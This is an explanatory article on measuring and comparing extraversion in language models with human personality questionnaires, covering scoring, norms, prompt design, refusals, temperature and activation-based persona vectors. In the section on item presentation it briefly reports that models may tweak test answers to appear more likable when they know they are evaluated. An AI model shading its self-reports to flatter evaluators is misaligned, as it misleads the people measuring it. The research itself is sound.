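# Are chatbots extroverted by default? Measuring and prompting personality in language models

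## Extraversion, personality tests and language models

Extraversion is a personality trait that covers sociability, talkativeness, assertiveness and energy. Psychologists have measured it in people for decades, mostly by questionnaire. Since about 2022 researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many models' answers score as agreeable, conscientious and calm, but the findings on extraversion are mixed. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this field. Psychometrics is the science of measuring psychological attributes with tests.

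### The Big Five and the facets of extraversion

Most of this work relies on the Big Five, which describes personality using five broad traits. People high in openness are imaginative and willing to try new things. Conscientious people are organised and disciplined. Agreeable people are kind, compassionate and tolerant. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety, sadness and other negative emotions, and some researchers report its reverse, emotional stability, instead. Extroverted people are outgoing, energetic and assertive, and introverted people are less so. Each trait is a continuum, with most people somewhere in the middle.

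Every broad trait bundles together several narrower ones, which psychologists call facets. Johnson (2014), in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*, shortened a 300-item questionnaire to 120 items and kept its six facets of extraversion. These are some of the statements that respondents rate:

| Facet | Statement at the extroverted end | Statement at the introverted end |
|---|---|---|
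| Friendliness | Make friends easily | Keep others at a distance |
| Gregariousness | Love large parties | Prefer to be alone |
| Assertiveness | Take charge | Wait for others to lead the way |
| Activity level | Am always busy | Like to take it easy |
| Excitement-seeking | Seek adventure | (none in the short version) |
| Cheerfulness | Radiate joy | (none in the short version) |

The test items distinguish friendliness, which is warmth and ease with people, from gregariousness, which is a liking for crowds. Suppose a respondent averages 5 out of 5 on friendliness and cheerfulness, 4 on assertiveness and activity level, and 2 on gregariousness and excitement-seeking. This person avoids parties and would rather be alone, but their overall average is 3.67, well towards the extroverted end. A chatbot trained to be pleasant and helpful could easily have a similar profile, so the facet scores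 are worth reading alongside the overall average.

Warmth is also related to both extraversion and agreeableness. Johnson analysed the answers of more than 300,000 people who took the 300-item version online. Altruism ("Love to help others") is classified as a facet of agreeableness, yet it correlated at 0.45 with the statistical dimension that most of the extraversion facets share. Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, found a similar overlap when they revised an older questionnaire. They changed the item "Can be cold and aloof" to "Can be cold and uncaring" to tie it more closely to agreeableness and less to extraversion.

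Soto and John divided extraversion into three facets instead of six: sociability, assertiveness and energy level. Sociability and assertiveness correlated at 0.54 among the 1,000 adults in their internet sample, so the two facets share a bit under a third of their variation. Many people could therefore be sociable without being assertive.

### How a questionnaire turns into a score

An item is one statement on a questionnaire, which the respondent usually rates on a five-point scale. Many tests in this field draw on the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of such statements. Its scale runs from 1, "very inaccurate", to 5, "very accurate".

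Some items describe an extroverted person and others an introverted one. Agreeing with "Don't talk a lot" is a sign of introversion, so the item is reverse-keyed, meaning the scorer flips the answer before adding it to the total. Under IPIP's scoring rule, "very inaccurate" earns 5 points on a reverse-keyed item and "very accurate" earns 1, which is the same as subtracting the usual score from 6. The official score is the sum of the points, but dividing it by the number of items gives an average on the original 1-to-5 scale, which is easier to read.

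Here is an invented respondent answering the four extraversion items from IPIP's Mini-IPIP6, a very short questionnaire:

| Item | Keying | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | normal | 2 | 2 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties | normal | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 2 | 4 |

The points add up to 14, and 14 divided by 4 is 3.5.

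Reverse-keyed items also partly protect against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. A respondent who answered "very accurate" to all four items above would score 5, 5, 1 and 1, for an average of 3. If all four items were normally keyed, the same respondent would average 5, the highest possible extraversion score.

How well this works depends on the balance between normal and reverse-keyed items. Soto and John put equal numbers of each on every scale. In Johnson's 120-item version, 75% of the extraversion items are normally keyed, so someone who agreed strongly with everything would score 4.0. Johnson knowingly accepted the imbalance, having seen little convincing evidence that such response habits matter much in personality tests, but that judgement was about people, not language models.

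### Above the midpoint, or above other people?

A score of 3.5 is above the scale's midpoint of 3, but whether it makes the respondent extroverted depends on the comparison. The score can be compared with the midpoint or with a human norm, which is the mean and spread of scores in a stated sample of people. Soto and John's internet sample had a mean extraversion of 3.23 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.80. A chatbot that scored 3.1 on the same questionnaire would therefore be slightly extroverted by the midpoint but slightly introverted by this human norm.

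To compare with a norm, researchers can use the standardised difference:

$$d = \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{human mean}}{\text{human standard deviation}}$$

A value of 0 means the model matches the average person, and a value of 1 means it scores one standard deviation above. A score of 3.6 is only 0.46 standard deviations above average ((3.6 − 3.23) / 0.80), even though it looks clearly extroverted on a five-point scale.

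A rough rule in IPIP's guidance on interpreting scores is to count anyone within half a standard deviation of the mean as average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 38% of people fall in that band, with 31% above it and 31% below. On Soto and John's figures, the band runs from 2.83 to 3.63, so the score of 3.6, which is 0.46 standard deviations above the mean, falls just inside it.

Some researchers report percentiles instead. *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models* (Caron and Srivastava, 2022) compared two early models, BERT and GPT-2, with survey data from about a million people. Both models scored fairly near the human median for extraversion.

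Whether a score counts as high can depend on the comparison group. In Soto and John's internet sample, men averaged 3.15 and women 3.31. A score of 3.6 is 0.58 standard deviations above the men's average and 0.36 above the women's, so by the half-a-deviation rule it is high for a man but average for a woman. Age and country can matter too. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) has separate tables for different age groups, based on data from 18,591 people.

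IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* goes further and warns that most ready-made norms are misleading. It advises computing the mean and spread from one's own group, such as the class of students who took the test. A chatbot has no such group, and no age, sex or nationality to determine which table of norms applies, so using any human norm for it is a convention. The best a researcher can do is use a large sample that took the same questionnaire and state which sample it was.

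### The main questionnaires, and the types

Research on language models often uses three questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory (BFI) dates from 1991 and has 44 short phrases, such as "Is talkative", which a person can finish in five to ten minutes. Its designers did not plan it around facets. The BFI-2, Soto and John's revision, has 60 items, 12 of them for extraversion. The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, ten for each of 30 facets, so 60 items measure extraversion. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg created it as a free counterpart to the commercial NEO Personality Inventory. Shorter related questionnaires include Johnson's 120-item version and a 50-item IPIP questionnaire with ten items for extraversion.

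Scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable. Unlike the BFI-2, the IPIP-NEO includes excitement-seeking as a facet of extraversion, so a respondent who is talkative and energetic but cautious would probably look more extroverted on the BFI-2.

Many readers will know extraversion from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 four-letter types. The first letter is E for extraverted or I for introverted. Some studies of chatbots use these types, which are easy to write into a prompt, but a single letter discards most of the measurement. If the five-point scale were cut at 3, respondents scoring 2.95 and 3.05 would get opposite letters despite answering almost identically, while those scoring 3.05 and 4.9 would get the same letter. That cut would also label Soto and John's average respondent an E. IPIP's guidance advises against sorting people into introverts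 and extraverts at all, because the trait is a continuum.

### Reliability and validity

These scores can be trusted only if the test is reliable, meaning that it measures consistently across its items or across repetitions. The usual statistic for consistency across items is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to the items rise and fall together. For BFI-2 extraversion, alpha was 0.88. When 110 students took the questionnaire again eight weeks later, their extraversion scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.84.

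Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait it claims to measure, and a test can be perfectly reliable without it. Psychologists look for several kinds of evidence:

- Convergent validity means that the score agrees with other measures of the same trait. Soto and John found that BFI-2 scores correlated on average at 0.92 with the original BFI and at 0.72 to 0.82 with four other inventories.
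- Discriminant validity means that the score does not simply follow measures of different traits. Correlations between different BFI-2 traits averaged only about 0.2 in size.
- Criterion validity means that the score is related to things outside the test that theory connects with the trait. In Soto and John's student sample, those who reported more power-seeking behaviour tended to be more extroverted and less agreeable.

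Self-reported extraversion scores also agree well with other people's ratings. Students' own scores correlated at 0.69 with ratings from a friend, partner or other person who knew them, the highest correlation for any of the five traits.

These results don't automatically carry over to language models, so researchers have to collect the evidence again. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, did so for 18 models. They gave each model both the IPIP-NEO and the BFI and checked whether the two tests' scores for the same trait, such as extraversion, agreed. For discriminant validity, they required correlations between matching traits to exceed those between non-matching traits by at least 0.40 on average. For criterion validity, they used 11 further psychological tests.

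Those 11 criteria are weaker evidence than they may sound, because they too are based on a model's answers to test items. A model could pass by keeping up the same persona across all the tests, even if it didn't behave that way elsewhere. Serapio-García and colleagues recognise that answering agreeably is different from behaving agreeably, and they also examined social media posts that the models wrote.

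### What "personality" can mean for a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers usually train a model in two phases. They first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, articles and websites, which produces a base model. They then train it on a smaller set of human-written examples or on human judgements of its output. This produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and replies as an assistant.

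The distinction matters for personality because a base model continues whatever text it receives. The continuation will probably sound shy if the text opens like a shy teenager's diary, but not if it opens like a sales pitch. This makes it hard to say which voice is the model's own.

The question of a default makes more sense for chatbots, which are nearly always instruction-tuned. A chatbot's default persona is the character it shows when no prompt assigns it one. An induced persona is one that somebody assigns through a prompt, more training or intervention on the model's internal activity.

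In people, personality means characteristic patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour. A chatbot may have no inner life, and researchers mostly avoid that issue by limiting their claims. Ye and colleagues treat a trait in a model as a systematic pattern in its responses, without implying a psychological state behind it. Serapio-García and colleagues call the personality "synthetic" for the same reason, and Caron and Srivastava refer to the personality that people perceive in a model's text.

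On this reading, calling a chatbot extroverted means that its output regularly resembles what extroverted people say and write. Researchers can check this without settling whether chatbots are conscious. Regular resemblance may be hard to show, though, because psychologists think of a trait as an enduring tendency, and a language model's answers can shift with the wording of a prompt or the text that comes before it. Ye and colleagues think this challenges the idea that a model has stable traits. They also consider it unsettled whether tests made for people measure a real underlying pattern in models or only a good imitation of how people answer.

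## Giving a personality test to a chatbot

An evaluator who gives a personality questionnaire to a chatbot has to make more decisions than someone testing a person usually does: how to word the request, what to do with refusals, whether the chatbot can see its earlier answers, how random its output should be, and how often to repeat the test. Each choice can change the extraversion score, so two evaluators can get different results from the same model and items.

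### The questionnaire and the instruction

Some items, such as "Love large parties," suit a chatbot badly because it cannot attend parties. "Is talkative" fits better because anyone can see talkativeness in a chatbot's replies. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn (2026) went further and argued that human personality frameworks give a misleading picture of language models, and called for frameworks designed for them. But a test designed for chatbots has no human norm, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot is more extroverted than people still needs a questionnaire that people have taken. The BFI-2, with its 12 short extraversion items, is a practical choice.

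Rewriting the awkward items doesn't seem to make the answers steadier. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues adapted the BFI for language models, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. Answers to the adapted items varied about as much from run to run as answers to the originals.

The evaluator then writes an instruction. *Personality at Scale*, an earlier workshop paper by Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, prints its instruction in full. The researchers told the model that it was taking part in a psychological evaluation, required whole numbers from 1 to 5 and did not allow "N/A" as an answer. Each rating had to follow the number of its statement, as in "1: 4". This strict format makes the replies easy for a program to read, but telling the model that it is taking a psychological test may encourage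 flattering answers. Simply asking the chatbot to rate how well a statement describes it makes the purpose less obvious.

Chatbots also receive a system prompt, a block of text that sets the assistant's role before the conversation starts. Tosato and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant" as their baseline. This prompt already assigns a role, and helpfulness is close to the friendliness facet of extraversion. To measure the default persona, the evaluator should leave the system prompt empty or use whatever the finished product uses, and report which.

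### Refusals and invalid answers

A chatbot may reply that it is an AI and has no personality to rate. What the evaluator does next can matter more than the answers themselves. Take the four Mini-IPIP6 items again and suppose that a chatbot strongly rejects "Don't talk a lot" (5 points after reversal), mostly accepts "Keep in the background" (2 points) and declines to answer the two items that mention parties. The final score depends on the rule for missing answers:

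| Rule | Calculation | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the two refusals | (5 + 2) / 2 | 3.50 |
| Fill each refusal with the midpoint, 3 | (5 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 4 | 3.25 |
| Insist on a number, and receive 1 and 2 | (5 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 4 | 2.50 |

The same chatbot scores above the midpoint for extroversion under one rule for handling refusals and below it under another. Leaving out refusals is the most transparent rule, but it changes what the test covers, because the chatbot is likely to refuse mostly the items about parties and crowds.

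Published studies handle invalid answers differently. In the workshop paper, models with fewer than 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) often gave invalid answers. Tosato and colleagues mostly left these blank, but for one small model, Gemma 2B, they replaced "N/A" with 2.5, which they called neutral, although the midpoint of a 1-to-5 scale is 3. In the later paper, they discarded a whole run if it contained a single invalid answer. This keeps the data clean but can discard many runs. If 1% of answers were invalid at random, about 36% of runs through a 44-item questionnaire would contain at least one. If the refusals are not random, the remaining runs may also be ones in which the model was unusually likely to describe itself as a person.

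Some evaluators add a light role-play instruction to get past refusals. This produces more numerical answers, but they may reflect the role instead of the chatbot's default persona.

### One item at a time, or all together

A chatbot that has already rated itself 5 on "Is talkative" is more likely to rate itself 5 on "Is outgoing, sociable", because its first answer is part of the input for the second. *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, describes this as a flaw in earlier research, which gave models whole questionnaires at once. Serapio-García and colleagues, who varied their prompts to create 1,250 simulated profiles, therefore presented each item separately. *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, from Neuroscience News, reports that seeing many questions can also raise GPT-4's extraversion score.

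When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, it may copy the pattern of its earlier answers. This raises Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency across items, so a high alpha from such a test is weak evidence of a consistent trait.

Presenting the items together still has advantages. Human norms come from people who saw the whole questionnaire, so this matches their conditions more closely. It also takes one request instead of 60. And if users will have long conversations with the chatbot, an evaluator may want to know how its self-description drifts during one.

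### Order, paraphrase and conversation history

The later paper by Tosato and colleagues measured how far these choices matter. They tested 29 models from eight families, among them Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Claude, and collected more than two million responses to the BFI and a questionnaire on manipulative and callous traits. In the main experiments they asked the items one by one in a continuing conversation, and they set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. They then changed one thing at a time:

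- They shuffled the items into 250 random orders.
- They had a large model, Qwen3 235B, write 100 paraphrases of every item, which two of the researchers checked and improved.
- They compared a continuing conversation with one in which the model could not see earlier questions and answers.
- They switched step-by-step reasoning on and off, or turned its level up and down.

Tosato and colleagues mainly measured the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same item across runs. It exceeded 0.3 on the five-point scale even for models with over 400 billion parameters, although the only intended change was the order of the questions. Larger models were steadier overall than smaller ones and scored higher on the four favourable traits, including extraversion. The researchers suspect that part of this steadiness is a ceiling effect, since ratings already close to 5 have little room to vary.

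Model size also affected which changes made the answers less consistent. In the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, keeping the conversation history greatly increased the variation, but paraphrasing added no significant variation beyond that from shuffling. In the four larger models, history made the answers more consistent and paraphrasing made them less so. This second result needs confirmation because it comes from only four models. In the workshop paper, which used 100 shuffled runs per condition, history made large models more consistent only when the questions came one at a time, and it increased the variation when they came in batches of 11.

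In this work, shuffling the items had an effect only when the model could see the earlier ones. Opening a new conversation for every item therefore eliminates order effects and leaves the evaluator with only wording to worry about.

Wording is harder to deal with. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) worded the same test items in three ways and found that models and people differed markedly in how they interpreted the items' core meaning. It also found that models' scores varied greatly when it repeated the test.

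The standard deviation of 0.3 is for a single item, but the BFI's extraversion score averages eight. The standard deviation of that average is about 0.11 (0.3 / √8) if the answers vary independently, and 0.3 if they all rise and fall together. Answers are more likely to move together when the items share a conversation, which is another reason for asking each item in a separate one.

### Generated answers, probabilities and temperature

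An evaluator can get a model's rating for an item in two ways. The first is to let the model generate a reply and read the number, as a user would. The second, if the software gives access, is to look up the probability that the model assigns to each of the tokens "1" to "5" and compute the average rating from those. The second method needs only one request per item and picks up a leaning that a single reply would hide. But some companies don't release the probabilities, and Tosato and colleagues could not get them for Claude.

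Temperature controls how the software turns a model's internal scores into probabilities. If the model gives answer *k* the score *z* and the temperature is *T*, then

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j/T}}$$

when the only possible answers are 1 to 5. At temperatures near 0 the highest-scoring answer wins every time, and high temperatures flatten the differences. Here is an invented model rating "Is talkative":

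| Temperature | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2% | 8% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 3.68 |
| 2 | 7.2% | 14.4% | 22.8% | 39.5% | 16.1% | 3.43 |

The model is the same in all three rows, but its rating falls by more than half a point. In this example, randomness moves the rating towards the middle of the scale.

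*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) gave the BFI-2 to six fairly small models, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 9B, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2 and pooled the results. Extraversion rose with temperature (correlation 0.50) and neuroticism fell (correlation −0.59). Temperature accounted for about 25% of the variation in extraversion and 35% in neuroticism. The other three traits showed no significant change.

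They point to human studies that link creativity with high extraversion and low neuroticism, but warn that temperature is not a psychological property and is only a rough stand-in for creativity. The pull towards the middle is a simpler possible explanation, but it fits only if the starting scores were unusual. Purely random answers average 3 on every trait, so extraversion would have to start below 3 to rise towards it, and neuroticism would have to start above 3 to fall, although most chatbots describe themselves as calm.

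The finding is also tentative. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou asked each item only once at each temperature, call the analysis exploratory and note that responses were fairly stable up to a temperature of about 0.5. By contrast, *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave the BFI to three OpenAI models 20 times each and found that changes in temperature and reasoning effort altered the spread of scores but left the averages largely unchanged. On current evidence, researchers should fix and report the temperature, and should not count a shift in extraversion at high temperatures as a change of character until repeated tests show the same shift.

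In experiments by Tosato and colleagues, models that reasoned before answering varied more from run to run, but most of those whose probabilities were available became more certain of each individual answer. This is probably because the model writes a different justification each time and then commits to the number that follows from it. The probabilities from one reasoned answer would therefore make the score look much more stable than it is.

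### How many repetitions

Repeating the test shows how much a model's score varies. In the OpenAI comparison, GPT-5 averaged 3.10 on extraversion across its 20 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.37. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of runs would score between 2.4 and 3.8, so two evaluators who each ran the test once could disagree about whether GPT-5 is introverted or extroverted.

The uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The margin is about 0.16 either way with 20 runs, 0.13 with 30, and 0.07 with 100. Beyond about 30, extra runs add little precision, and it is more useful to test a second or third wording of the instruction. Repeating one prompt a thousand times gives a very precise score for that prompt, but it doesn't remove any bias caused by the wording.

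Repeating a test over weeks is a separate matter, because companies update their models. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the BFI every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, a period in which OpenAI replaced one version of the model with another. Consistency over time also differs between models. *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?* (Scimex) describes research from the University of Novi Sad in which Llama 3 and GPT-4o were more consistent than GPT-4 and Gemini.

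### Language

A chatbot's personality profile can change when the questionnaire is translated. *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an October 2026 article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.hu, reports on a study in *Royal Society Open Science*. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China gave the BFI-2 to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat in English and Chinese. They also tested Le Chat, which comes from the French company Mistral, in French, and repeated every test 30 times.

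PCWPlus.hu gives scores only for openness. ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 averaged 4.38 in English and 4.81 in Chinese. These opposite shifts suggest that the effect of language depends on the model, perhaps on what it learned from text in each language. If the Chinese items were simply easier or harder to agree with, both models' scores should have moved in the same direction. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, because each model's answers were fairly consistent across repetitions.

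We can't tell from these numbers how much extraversion differs between languages. But a gap of 0.71 on any trait is large enough that an English result should not be used in place of a Chinese one. If a chatbot serves users in both languages, its evaluator has to test it in both and compare each score with a norm from people who took the questionnaire in that language.

### Items the model may have memorised

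Websites, theses and articles reprint the IPIP statements with their scoring keys, and the BFI is just as easy to find. A language model was probably trained on many of these items, next to explanations of what each one measures and examples of how people answer. When it rates "Am the life of the party", it may be reproducing a pattern from those pages, and the rating might not match how it writes in ordinary conversation.

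For this reason, some researchers restructure the questionnaires before giving them to models, so that the statements no longer match text from the training data. Models tested this way still tended to score high on agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness. Extraversion was not among these traits, which fits the mixed findings on it elsewhere.

Comparing a model's answers to original and reworded items can expose memorisation. The larger models in the study by Tosato and colleagues became less consistent when items were paraphrased, but this may be either because they had memorised more of the original wording or because they react more to small differences in meaning. Rewording also weakens the comparison with the human norm, since people never rated the new statements. It makes sense to take the main score from the original items and use the reworded ones as a check.

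### Scores from internal activations

An evaluator who can run the model on their own computers can skip the ratings and measure the network's internal activity instead. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that some character traits correspond to directions in the space of these numbers.

To find a direction for extraversion, an evaluator prompts the model to be very extroverted and then very introverted, records the activations in both cases and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a vector, *v*. The model then answers ordinary questions with no persona, and the evaluator measures how far its activations, *h*, lie along that vector:

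$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

We can then place the default persona's score between these two extremes. If the introverted prompt gives a score of 2, the extroverted prompt gives 10 and the default gives 7, the default is five-eighths of the way from the introverted score to the extroverted one.

This score should be steadier than a questionnaire's, because it averages over hundreds of tokens and can take any value, while a questionnaire rating can only change in whole points. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic call such directions persona vectors. According to Tosato and colleagues, the researchers used them to track fluctuations in a model's character during use and to predict unintended changes.

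An activation score can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. If the extroverted prompt mostly produces exclamation marks and cheerful greetings, the vector will capture cheerfulness but little assertiveness. The scores also have no human norm, because nobody can record comparable activations from a person. They are useful for tracking one model across prompts or versions, but they cannot show that it is more extroverted than people.

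### A protocol that another evaluator can repeat

The following procedure measures the extraversion of a default persona in one language:

1. Record the exact model version, the dates, the system prompt, the temperature and the reasoning setting. Use the settings that users will get.
2. Take the 12 extraversion items of the BFI-2 in their original wording, and write one paraphrase of each. The other 48 items are optional, because separate conversations prevent one item from affecting another.
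3. Write three plain versions of the instruction. Each asks how well the statement describes the chatbot and requests a single number from 1 to 5.
4. Open a new conversation for every item.
5. Run every combination of instruction and item set 30 times. Three instructions and two item sets make six combinations, or 2,160 short requests in all.
6. If a reply contains no valid number, repeat the request once. If that fails too, record the answer as missing, and never fill the gap with a midpoint.
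7. Reverse the reverse-keyed items, then report the average, the three facet scores, the standard deviation across runs and the share of missing answers, separately for each combination.
8. Repeat a smaller set of runs at temperature 0, and another in one continuing conversation with the items shuffled. Keep these results apart from the main score.
9. Publish the prompts and the raw replies.

Several signs suggest that a run has failed:

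- Missing answers cluster on particular items, such as those about energy. The remaining items then measure only part of the trait.
- The chatbot gives the same number to every item. On the BFI-2 this always produces a score of exactly 3, which looks like a moderate personality.
- The program misreads the replies. With answers in the form "1: 4", a careless program may record the number of the statement as the rating.
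- The average differs by more than 0.4 between two versions of the instruction. That is half the standard deviation in Soto and John's internet sample, enough to move a chatbot from average to clearly extroverted by changing a sentence.
- The original and paraphrased items disagree by a similar amount.
- The company updates the model partway through, in which case the evaluator has to start again.

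## Comparing default scores with human scores

Whether a chatbot with no assigned persona scores as extroverted depends on the model, the questionnaire and the comparison group. GPT-3.5-turbo scores well above the human average, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 score almost exactly at it. Other companies' models score from average to very high, and some chatbots are classified as introverts on tests that sort people into types.

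### Three OpenAI models and a human norm

The most direct comparison comes from *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (*Scientific Reports*, June 2026). It mainly studies how personality prompts affect cooperation in a game, but the researchers first measured the default personalities of GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with 20 runs of the BFI. They repeated a question whenever the reply wasn't a valid number.

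For the human norm, they took data that the psychologist Sanjay Srivastava and colleagues had published as percentages of the maximum possible score, and converted them to the 1-to-5 scale. The table shows the average scores, with standardised differences from the human mean in brackets:

| Trait | People: mean (SD) | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.78 (+0.67) | 3.15 (−0.03) | 3.10 (−0.09) |
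| Openness | 3.98 (0.66) | 4.58 (+0.91) | 4.68 (+1.06) | 4.69 (+1.08) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 (0.73) | 4.06 (+0.70) | 4.12 (+0.78) | 4.69 (+1.56) |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 (0.72) | 4.24 (+0.81) | 4.27 (+0.85) | 4.27 (+0.85) |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 (0.88) | 1.96 (−1.23) | 1.98 (−1.20) | 2.11 (−1.06) |

If human scores follow a bell curve, GPT-3.5-turbo is more extroverted than about 75% of people, GPT-4o than 49% and GPT-5 than 46%. Only GPT-3.5-turbo counts as extroverted under IPIP's rule, which requires a score at least half a standard deviation above the mean.

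GPT-5 scored 3.10, between the scale's midpoint of 3 and the human mean of 3.18. Given the margin of error for 20 runs, its long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 2.94 to 3.26. That range includes both the midpoint and the human mean, so neither difference is safe to interpret. GPT-4o's range, 3.03 to 3.27, is just above the midpoint but includes the human mean. GPT-3.5-turbo's range, 3.73 to 3.83, is above both.

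Extraversion is the only trait on which GPT-4o and GPT-5 resemble an average person. GPT-5 scores 1.56 standard deviations above the human mean on conscientiousness, higher than about 94% of people. It also scores more than one standard deviation above the mean on openness and more than one below it on neuroticism.

The choice of norm makes little difference here. GPT-3.5-turbo would score +0.69, GPT-4o −0.10 and GPT-5 −0.16 against Soto and John's internet sample, which took the newer BFI-2.

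The cooperation study is less convincing when it argues that the models have stable personalities. The researchers point out that scores varied much less between a model's runs (standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.39) than between people (0.66 to 0.90). But it would be fairer to compare a model's runs with one person's scores on repeated tests. Soto and John's retest correlation of 0.84 implies that a person's extraversion score typically varies by about 0.32 between sittings (0.80 × √(1 − 0.84)). GPT-5's standard deviation for extraversion was 0.37, so it was no steadier than a person on this trait, even though Soto and John's students took the tests eight weeks apart.

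### Scores from 2026 models

Results from a larger set of models suggest that newer chatbots are still extroverted, although the results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 might suggest otherwise. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 25 models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 44-item BFI in March 2026. It gave each model every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time, at a temperature of 1. Refusals had almost disappeared, with no model refusing more than 0.1% of the questions.

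Averaged over all 25 models, the normally keyed extraversion items scored 3.89 and the reverse-keyed ones 3.26. The BFI has five normally keyed extraversion items and three reverse-keyed ones, so the whole scale averages about 3.65:

$$\frac{5 \times 3.89 + 3 \times 3.26}{8} \approx 3.65$$

This is above the human mean of 3.18, with a standardised difference of +0.53, just above the average band. The calculation assumes that 3.26 is the score after reversal, as Contreras's scoring rule suggests. If it is instead the models' raw agreement with the reverse-keyed statements, the average falls to 3.46 and the standardised difference to +0.31, which counts as average. So the typical chatbot of early 2026 seems somewhat more extroverted than the typical person.

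Even this modest conclusion rests on a scale with poor internal consistency. Cronbach's alpha was 0.167 for all eight items and 0.932 for the five normally keyed ones. The models that agreed most with items like "Is talkative" were not reliably the ones that disagreed most with items like "Tends to be quiet". Contreras therefore compared the models on the normally keyed items alone. Those scores are more consistent, but they can't be compared directly with human norms, which use all eight items.

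The published profiles of individual models don't show whether chatbots are more extroverted than people either. They are z-scores, which measure only how far each model is from the average of the 25 models. Z-scores can also make tiny differences look large. If all 25 models scored between 3.60 and 3.70, the highest would still look strongly extroverted.

Zierahn tested 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in Big Five scores. Contreras interpreted the spread of the 25 profiles as evidence that the BFI does distinguish between models. The two findings are compatible if a few models stand out and most are close together. The 0.68-point gap in extraversion between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5 is real, but a ranking of 20 chatbots on this trait would probably depend mostly on differences too small to matter.

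*Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026), from a smaller project by AI Psychometrics Lab, used a different questionnaire, the 120-item IPIP-NEO. Its main sample has 20 scored runs of 12 models with no persona, from December 2025 to March 2026. The lab presented each item in its own conversation and averaged five answers to it. The extraversion score was 81.6 out of 120, or 3.40 per item on the 24-item scale, compared with 4.49 for conscientiousness and 4.35 for agreeableness.

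Extraversion scores varied widely between models. Grok-4.1-fast scored 98.3, or 4.10 per item, although that figure includes runs for which the lab had no record of the persona setting. Mistral-small-creative scored highest, but its score comes from a single run. Six of the 20 runs came from Nemotron, a family of models that scored closer to the middle of the scale on all traits. These runs pull the overall mean towards 3, so another selection of chatbots could easily have produced a higher mean.

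AI Psychometrics Lab calls the average extraversion score of 3.40 "moderate" and does not compare it with a human sample. The score is above the midpoint, but so is the average person's score on the BFI and the BFI-2. Twomey and Johnson's public norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland would make the comparison easy. The BFI average of 3.18 would not be suitable, because the IPIP-NEO also covers cheerfulness and excitement-seeking.

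### Older models that came out as extroverts

Much of the evidence for an extroverted default comes from models that are now several generations old. *Open Models, Closed Minds?* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and run. All were available in early 2024, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The researchers asked each model the 60 questions from 16Personalities, a website that assigns MBTI-style types, and the 44 items of the BFI, one at a time and in random order.

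At a temperature close to 0, the most common type was ENFJ (extraverted, intuitive, feeling and judging). La Cava and Tagarelli note that this type is among the rarest in people, and they compare it to a teacher. The exceptions included Mistral (ESFJ) and Vicuna (ENTJ), which were both still extraverted, and Mixtral (INFJ), which was the only introvert.

At a higher temperature of 0.7, the Llama models, Gemma and Phi-3 remained ENFJ, while Mixtral became ENFJ in about 30% of its runs. Falcon, which had alternated between two types, now produced 12. Type is therefore stable for some of these models and close to random for others.

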